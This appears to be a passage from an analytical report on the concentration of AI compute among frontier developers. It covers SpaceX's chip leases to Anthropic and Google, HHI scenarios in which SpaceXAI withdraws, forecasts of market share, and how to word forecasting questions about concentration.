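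Two more leases followed, to Google and Reflection AI. The Reflection AI lease runs from 1 July 2026 through 2029, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Verdict reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. Epoch AI takes these to be Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent from a company that had about a tenth as many at the end of 2025. It is unclear how Google will divide the rented capacity between Google DeepMind and its cloud customers, so adding all of it to DeepMind's compute would be a mistake.

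SpaceX's own fleet kept growing throughout.

| | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at Colossus 1 and 2 | 554,000 H100e | about 1.4 million |
| Rented to Anthropic | none | about 280,000, possibly more |
| Left for SpaceXAI | 554,000, plus some rented from others | about 1.1 million, plus any rented from others |

Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure for SpaceXAI subtracts only Colossus 1. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, its $1.25 billion a month covers about 380,000 H100e, which would leave SpaceXAI with closer to a million. Either way, SpaceXAI had far more compute than the 635,000 H100e it had six months earlier, even after SpaceX moved a data center to a rival. SpaceXAI shows strong growth under a compute-use rule, no change under a training rule, and one of the fastest-growing fleets in the world in an ownership series.

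SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Most of this money comes from renting out chips. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes this business as "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's". One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion, or two thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

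Citing Anthropic's prospectus, UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company signed a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Business Today puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once all the capacity is available.

The larger agreements could change the conclusion about SpaceXAI. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, its $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. With Google's and Reflection AI's leases, SpaceX would be renting out nearly 1.3 million. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, and Colossus 1 adds 280,000, so SpaceXAI would keep around 800,000. It would keep only about 400,000 if Anthropic pays 30% less per H100e than Google, and about a million if Anthropic pays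 30% more.

SpaceXAI may therefore start 2027 with either more or less compute than a year earlier. Its share of the world's running compute has probably fallen from the 4% it held at the end of 2025. Chip sales suggest that the world's stock has at least doubled since then, and if so, even a million H100e would be less than 4%. SpaceXAI could recover much of the capacity it has rented out, because Anthropic can cancel the larger agreements with 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

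### If SpaceXAI withdrew

SpaceXAI has not withdrawn, but its position makes it a natural test of how a withdrawal would change the indices. The table below shows what would happen if SpaceXAI stopped developing models and its 635,000 H100e went elsewhere, using Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, before any of the leases. The 635,000 is the median in Epoch AI's documentation. With the launch table's 615,000, the HHI before the withdrawal would be 2,219 instead of 2,211. The middle column uses shares of the listed developers' compute. The last column uses shares of the 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide, and adds up the squared shares of the listed developers only.

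| What happens to SpaceXAI's compute | HHI among the listed developers | Their contribution to the world HHI |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal | 2,211 | 326 |
| Many small users take it | 2,617 | 311 |
| It goes out of service | 2,617 | 337 |
| Anthropic takes it | 2,611 | 385 |
| Google DeepMind takes it | 2,743 | 405 |
| OpenAI takes it | 2,797 | 413 |

Among the listed developers, the HHI rises by about 400 points whether SpaceXAI is dropped or its chips go to Anthropic, so the HHI alone is not enough to distinguish the two outcomes. If SpaceXAI is dropped and its chips scatter, OpenAI remains the largest of four developers, with 32% of their compute. If Anthropic takes the chips, it becomes the largest with 30%, ahead of OpenAI with 28%.

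When shares are measured against world compute, whether the index rises or falls depends on who takes over SpaceXAI's chips, as it should. SpaceXAI's 4% share contributes about 16 points, which disappear if small users get the chips. If Anthropic gets them, the index rises by about 59 points.

The estimated rise of 400 points is much more certain than the index's year-to-year changes, because most errors affect the figures before and after the withdrawal alike. If SpaceXAI's or Google DeepMind's compute is set to either end of its 90% interval, the rise from dropping SpaceXAI stays between about 390 and 460 points. Most of the rise comes from having one fewer developer, since the lowest possible HHI is 2,000 for five developers and 2,500 for four. The remaining four would be more equal in size than the five had been.

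After such a loss, it would take ten or eleven new entrants of Reflection AI's size, each with 46,000 H100e, to bring the HHI of the remaining developers back to its previous level.

The scattered case is less plausible here than for a developer that rents its chips from a general cloud company, because SpaceX already has Anthropic and Google as tenants and both could use more capacity. But SpaceX would still own the chips, and either side can end the original Anthropic agreements. The row in which Anthropic takes everything is therefore a reasonable guess at the immediate effect of a withdrawal, but a poor guide to who would have the chips several years later.

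### Whether to count a partial exit as a fraction

By mid-2026 SpaceX had rented out about a fifth of its Colossus fleet. Recording this as a fifth of an exit has two flaws that are hard to fix, although a yes-or-no rule gives the same answer before and after a developer's parent rents a rival 280,000 H100e.

The size of SpaceX's exit depends on the measure. The chips in Colossus 1 were 20% of SpaceX's fleet in mid-2026 but 44% of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. The lab's own compute grew by more than 70%, so by that measure there was no exit. By revenue, SpaceX would count as mostly a landlord. Each measure is defensible, but averaging them would not give a meaningful number.

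A fraction also gives the wrong change in the HHI. Suppose a developer with share a passes a share t of the total to a developer with share b. Expanding the squares gives

change in HHI = (a − t)² + (b + t)² − a² − b² = 2t(b − a + t)

Using the end-2025 figures, moving Colossus 1's 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the HHI by about 124 points, to 2,335. Taking 44% of the 400-point effect of a full transfer would give 176 points, about 40% too high. By the same formula, the index falls when a large developer transfers a small amount of compute to a smaller one. If OpenAI had rented the same 280,000 H100e to Anthropic, the HHI would have dropped by about 40 points. Estimating that change as a fraction of the effect of a full OpenAI exit would wrongly suggest that concentration had risen.

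The effective number of developers already gives the fractional count that such a rule is meant to provide. It is 4.5 for the five developers at the end of 2025, 4.3 after the transfer of Colossus 1 and 3.8 after a full withdrawal in favour of Anthropic. Calculating it requires only an estimate of who uses which chips, not a judgment about how much of a developer has left.

A partial exit should appear as a transfer of compute where the amounts are known and as a change of category where they are not. The case for counting a developer as a fraction is stronger where nobody has estimated the compute, as with 01.AI or Adept, but the analyst would have to guess the fraction, and a count of 8.6 developers would look more precise than the evidence behind it. Separate counts of the developers that train frontier models, those that train only smaller or specialised ones, and those that have stopped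 training give the same information without invented weights.

### What a published series should state

Most of the disagreements above would be easy to settle if a series on developers' compute published five things with every figure.

- The list of developers at each date, the cut-off for joining it, and how long a developer can go without training a new model before it drops out.
- Separate figures for the compute each developer or its parent owns, rents from others and rents to others, as well as what the developer uses.
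- Where a departing developer's compute went or, if nobody knows, the index under both extremes, with the chips scattered among small users and with the largest remaining developer taking them all.
- Shares of the listed developers' total and shares of world compute, side by side.
- After a merger, the earlier figures both as they stood at the time and with the merged developers combined throughout.

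If an analyst added Colossus 1 to Anthropic's compute without subtracting it from SpaceXAI's, the HHI on the end-2025 figures would be 2,203 instead of 2,335. That is slightly below its level before the lease, so the double count would hide the whole rise. Epoch AI plans to avoid this by subtracting compute that SpaceX rents to other companies. It will also probably group SpaceXAI with Cursor, because the two teams develop models together. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* reports that SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion.

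SpaceX's accounts include xAI's and X's results for all the periods shown, as if the businesses had always been together. A compute series could treat Cursor the same way, so that the purchase would not appear as growth at SpaceXAI. It should also keep the separate figures, because Cursor could choose its own suppliers of models and chips before the purchase, and the combined figures would show one independent buyer too few for that period.

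## Forecasts of concentration when developers may leave

Any forecast of concentration depends on an assumption about how many frontier developers the industry can support. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can.

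### Why economists expect few developers

Vipra and Korinek expected concentration at the frontier mainly because of the cost structure. A developer pays for training once (more than $100 million for GPT-4), then serves each extra customer at little cost, so its average cost falls as it sells more. One model can also do many jobs, from checking code to planning holidays, which makes a general developer cheaper than a set of specialists. Chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce, and early entrants already have them. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier.

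The number of developers that can stay at the frontier depends on the ratio of the industry's total earnings to each developer's cost of staying. Suppose that selling access to models earns the industry $200 billion a year after running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $40 billion a year. Then up to five developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying doubles and earnings stay the same, only two can.

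The cost of frontier training systems and developers' revenue have both grown quickly. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $35–45 billion in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The post named five companies with both frontier compute and the ambition to build general AI, and predicted that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have enough compute in 2026. All five were still developing models late that year, and Anthropic, whose place the post had called only plausible, was leading on benchmarks.

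Price competition is the first argument against the theory. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes leading models as very similar and unprotected by patents, and reports discounts of up to 75% in mid-2026. Open weights also let sellers enter without training a model. Many customers *multi-home*, meaning they use several suppliers at once, which makes it harder for one supplier to lock the others out. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey, for example, use both open and closed models.

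Falling prices are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because rivals with high fixed costs and low running costs can keep cutting prices until some of them can no longer pay for training. Persuasion describes the price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate, as Google did in search. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and UC Berkeley also expect a concentrated market. Although they accept that secrecy and intellectual property won't keep new firms out for long, they note that incumbents control computing infrastructure and other assets that entrants need (summarised in PYMNTS's *Experts Expect Limited Competition in Generative AI Industry*). The theory is probably right that there is pressure towards concentration at the frontier, but it doesn't predict when the market will concentrate or how many developers will survive.

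### How quickly two developers could use up the headroom

Most of the world's AI compute served users other than the top developers at the end of 2025. In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You worked out how long that headroom could last. The illustration, which You calls naive, gives two firms 20% of world compute and has them quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples:

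share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8 years. Both take about four months longer if the starting point is 18%, the share OpenAI and Anthropic held in Epoch AI's later median estimates.

The illustration makes the strong assumption that everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth. The two firms take 30% of new compute in the first year, 40% in the second, 53% in the third and 95% in the fifth, and after 5.6 years they would have all the chips in the world. You points out that long contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity to other users, so buying it may be difficult and expensive.

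Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a faster rise. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to get about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027, because they earn more from each chip than anyone else and can outbid other buyers. Patel thinks taking 70–80% of new compute in 2028 would be harder, because the two would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt, compared with $10–15 million now, and Google, Meta and Amazon might not sell to them.

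Patel's figures don't give the two developers a majority of the world's gigawatts. The world adds 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts in the three years and passes 200 by the end of 2028. If they take 30%, 45% and 75% of the additions, they end with about 87 gigawatts, or 44% at most. Patel's "most of the usable flops" therefore depends on their chips being newer than average, and so faster per watt.

None of these paths includes an exit. The table applies several changes to You's illustration. It splits the 20% into 12% and 8%, which is close to the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic.

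| Change to the illustration | Starting share | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| The smaller firm leaves and its chips scatter | 12% | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| The larger firm leaves and its chips scatter | 8% | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| One leaves and the other takes its chips | 20% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| A third firm with 10% grows as fast | 30% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| The two grow 3.5-fold a year | 20% | 4.5 | 9.0 |
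| World compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 20% | 1.5 | 2.9 |

If the leaver had a fraction f of the pair's compute and its chips scatter, every later date slips by

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(4/3) years

which is 1.8 years for the smaller firm and 3.2 for the larger. The delay is the same whether the exit comes in the first year or the fourth. A takeover leaves the dates unchanged, but at 40% of world compute a single firm contributes 1,600 points to the world HHI, while two firms with 24% and 16% contribute 832. A forecast of combined share can't tell these cases apart.

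Small changes in growth rates affect forecast concentration as much as exits do. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, so the 3.5-fold row is a realistic case.

An older forecast shows how much the choice of denominator matters. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, projected that at the end of 2027 OpenAI would use 20% of world compute, Google's AI lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%. Shares of the five developers' combined compute give an HHI of about 2,270, almost the same as the 2,219 estimated for the end of 2025. Shares of world compute give about 960 points for the five, three times the 2025 figure. The paper's forecast of 18 million H100e for the world's stock in 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later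 estimate of 20 million. Its ranking of xAI above Anthropic looks less accurate, since Anthropic had about twice xAI's compute by the end of 2025 and has since rented chips from xAI's parent company.

### What could drive developers out

A financial bust is the most discussed reason developers might leave. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year on railroads between 1870 and 1890, while the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for data centers between 2025 and 2032 works out to 3.63%, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. Financial panics followed the railroad boom in 1873, 1893 and 1896. According to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the largest technology firms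 have enough money to absorb short-term losses. They would therefore probably still be able to buy rivals in a crash.

Acquired chips would affect concentration less than acquired railroads did. If world compute triples in a year, a failed developer's fleet falls from 10% of the total to about 3% unless its buyer keeps adding chips. A severe bust would slow that growth, so the fleet's share would shrink more slowly. Policy could also change the outcome. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix 2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator treats a crash as an opportunity to reform the technology sector and wants lawmakers to prepare now. A rescue might instead keep a failing developer in business. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma objects to proposals for government stakes in AI companies because they stop markets from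 punishing bad bets.

A slowdown in AI development could also force exits. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all said they supported some form of slowdown. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports objections from smaller firms. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders, and argues that a freeze would give the market to whoever is ahead. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, says locked-out rivals can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

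Dylan Patel argues nearly the opposite, that safety rules have slowed the leading American labs much more than the Chinese developers of open models. A lab that holds back its best model earns less per megawatt and can't outbid others for chips as easily. The two sides have different rules in mind. A ban on training new models would stop followers from catching up, while limits on releasing the most capable models restrict only the developers that have them. A forecaster should therefore ask which kind of rule is more likely before predicting whether a slowdown would raise or lower concentration. An American freeze that Chinese developers ignored would not protect incumbents for long.

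Financing limits look less urgent for the leading developers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for TPU systems, $30 billion of it backed by Broadcom, and about $15.2 billion for five data centers, with conditional support from Google. The backed loans that make up most of the TPU debt pay 5.75% interest, while the riskiest part, which lacks that backing and is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

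This case is weak evidence about developers that have no supplier willing to guarantee their debts. Smaller developers could exit for lack of financing while the leaders borrow freely. Under the contracts, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over its TPU lease or arrange a sale of the chips. At the Lake Mariner site, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack, which rents the building on Anthropic's behalf, stopped paying. Anthropic's exit could therefore move capacity to Google, which already owns more AI chips than anyone else.

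Long commitments make it harder for a developer to shrink gradually when revenue disappoints, so default or a sale becomes more likely. According to *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, a Common Dreams opinion article that cites Anthropic's stock market filing, about $498 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure deals bind the company even if it never uses the capacity.

### Existing forecasts

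The closest thing to a published forecast of concentration is a survey of 362 people, mostly in foreign policy, that the Council on Foreign Relations ran between April and June 2026. Respondents placed a slider between 0, for two or three actors able to build frontier AI, and 100, for dozens. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected frontier capabilities to be concentrated in 2035 and 54% expected them to have spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

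Much of that disagreement could come from different definitions of "frontier". In May 2026, only two developers had models within three months of the leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but six were within nine months. Two forecasters who both expected this distribution to last until 2035 could have chosen quite different scores. The respondents' views on shocks are more useful. More than 60% thought nationalisation of a frontier lab or a serious accident would concentrate capabilities, and 43% thought a binding international treaty would do so.

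Forecasting platforms seem to have asked about the ingredients of concentration, but not about developers' shares.

| Question | Current forecast | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: total AI compute capacity on 1 January 2028, on a scale from below 15 million to above 200 million | None a month after it opened in September 2025 | Who uses the compute |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: whether anyone trains a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027 | Not published with the question's text | How many developers do so |
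| Forecasting Research Institute: capacity of hyperscale data centers at the end of 2030 | Median expert 92 gigawatts, superforecasters 86 | Who owns or uses them |

Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) would supply only the denominator for calculating developers' shares. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has a clear threshold and date, but developers rarely disclose training compute, so the event could happen without anyone being able to confirm it. The figures in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* date from late 2025 and are less than half of the 200 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects for a date two years earlier, partly because the institute counts only sites of at least 100 megawatts.

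### Writing a question that survives an exit

The question "Will AI compute be more concentrated in 2028?" could resolve either way on the same facts, partly because it doesn't specify a unit. Patel's figures imply that at least 50 gigawatts were running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 of them, or 7%. Epoch AI's estimates, measured in H100e, give the same two companies 18%. The question also doesn't specify which developers count, who gets credit for rented chips, or how to treat a developer that disappears.

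Here are two precise versions:

> Question 1: Will the HHI of compute use among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, based on each developer's share of their combined total, be at least 200 points higher on 31 December 2028 than on 31 December 2025?

> Question 2: Will the sum of the same developers' squared percentage shares of the world's running AI compute be at least 100 points higher on 31 December 2028 than on 31 December 2025?

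Both need the same small print:

- The source is the median estimates in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset, in the last release before 31 December 2029. Both dates use that release, so a revision can't look like a trend. The first release, in September 2026, stopped at December 2025, so a shorter deadline could miss the data.
- World compute is the total H100e sold by 30 September of each year, in Epoch AI's sales data.
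- If one of the five buys another, they count as one. A developer that an outside company buys stays on the list while it trains its own general models. One that has released no new model for 12 months and has announced no training run counts as zero.
- Rented chips count for the developer that uses them, and the landlord's figure excludes them. SpaceX's leases make this rule essential.
- Cloud companies' chips count as they did in the first release, even if Epoch AI later gives Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models a category of its own.

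The fixed list keeps newly added developers from lowering the first index, and the margins allow for uncertainty in the estimates, especially Google DeepMind's.

The next table shows that the two questions can have different answers. Every row except the first is an invented scenario. In the second, all five developers gain share while the smaller ones catch up. The third removes OpenAI from the 2025 figures. In the last, OpenAI and Anthropic grow at You's rates for three years while the others hold their shares of the world total.

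| Scenario | Question 1's index | Question 2's index | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2,219 | 325 | – |
| World shares of 13%, 13%, 13%, 11% and 10% | 2,022 | 728 | No, yes |
| OpenAI leaves and its chips scatter | about 2,750 | about 207 | Yes, no |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pull away | about 2,810 | about 1,130 | Yes, yes |

Forecasts by You, Dean and Dylan Patel all imply that the answer to the second question is yes, which seems likelier unless a large developer leaves. The first question is much closer to even odds, because the answer depends on whether Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI keep pace with the two leaders.

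The question also needs a rule for what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing. A good rule would have a named panel estimate the missing figures from company filings and chip sales, and void the question only if the panel can't agree on which side of the margin the answer falls. Always voiding the question would be simpler, but it would bias the forecast. A source is more likely to stop publishing, or to drop a developer, when companies disclose less, and a company in trouble may well disclose less. Voiding would then remove some of the futures in which a developer leaves, making the forecast too optimistic about survival. Epoch AI's ownership data can't replace the missing figures because they don't show who uses the chips.
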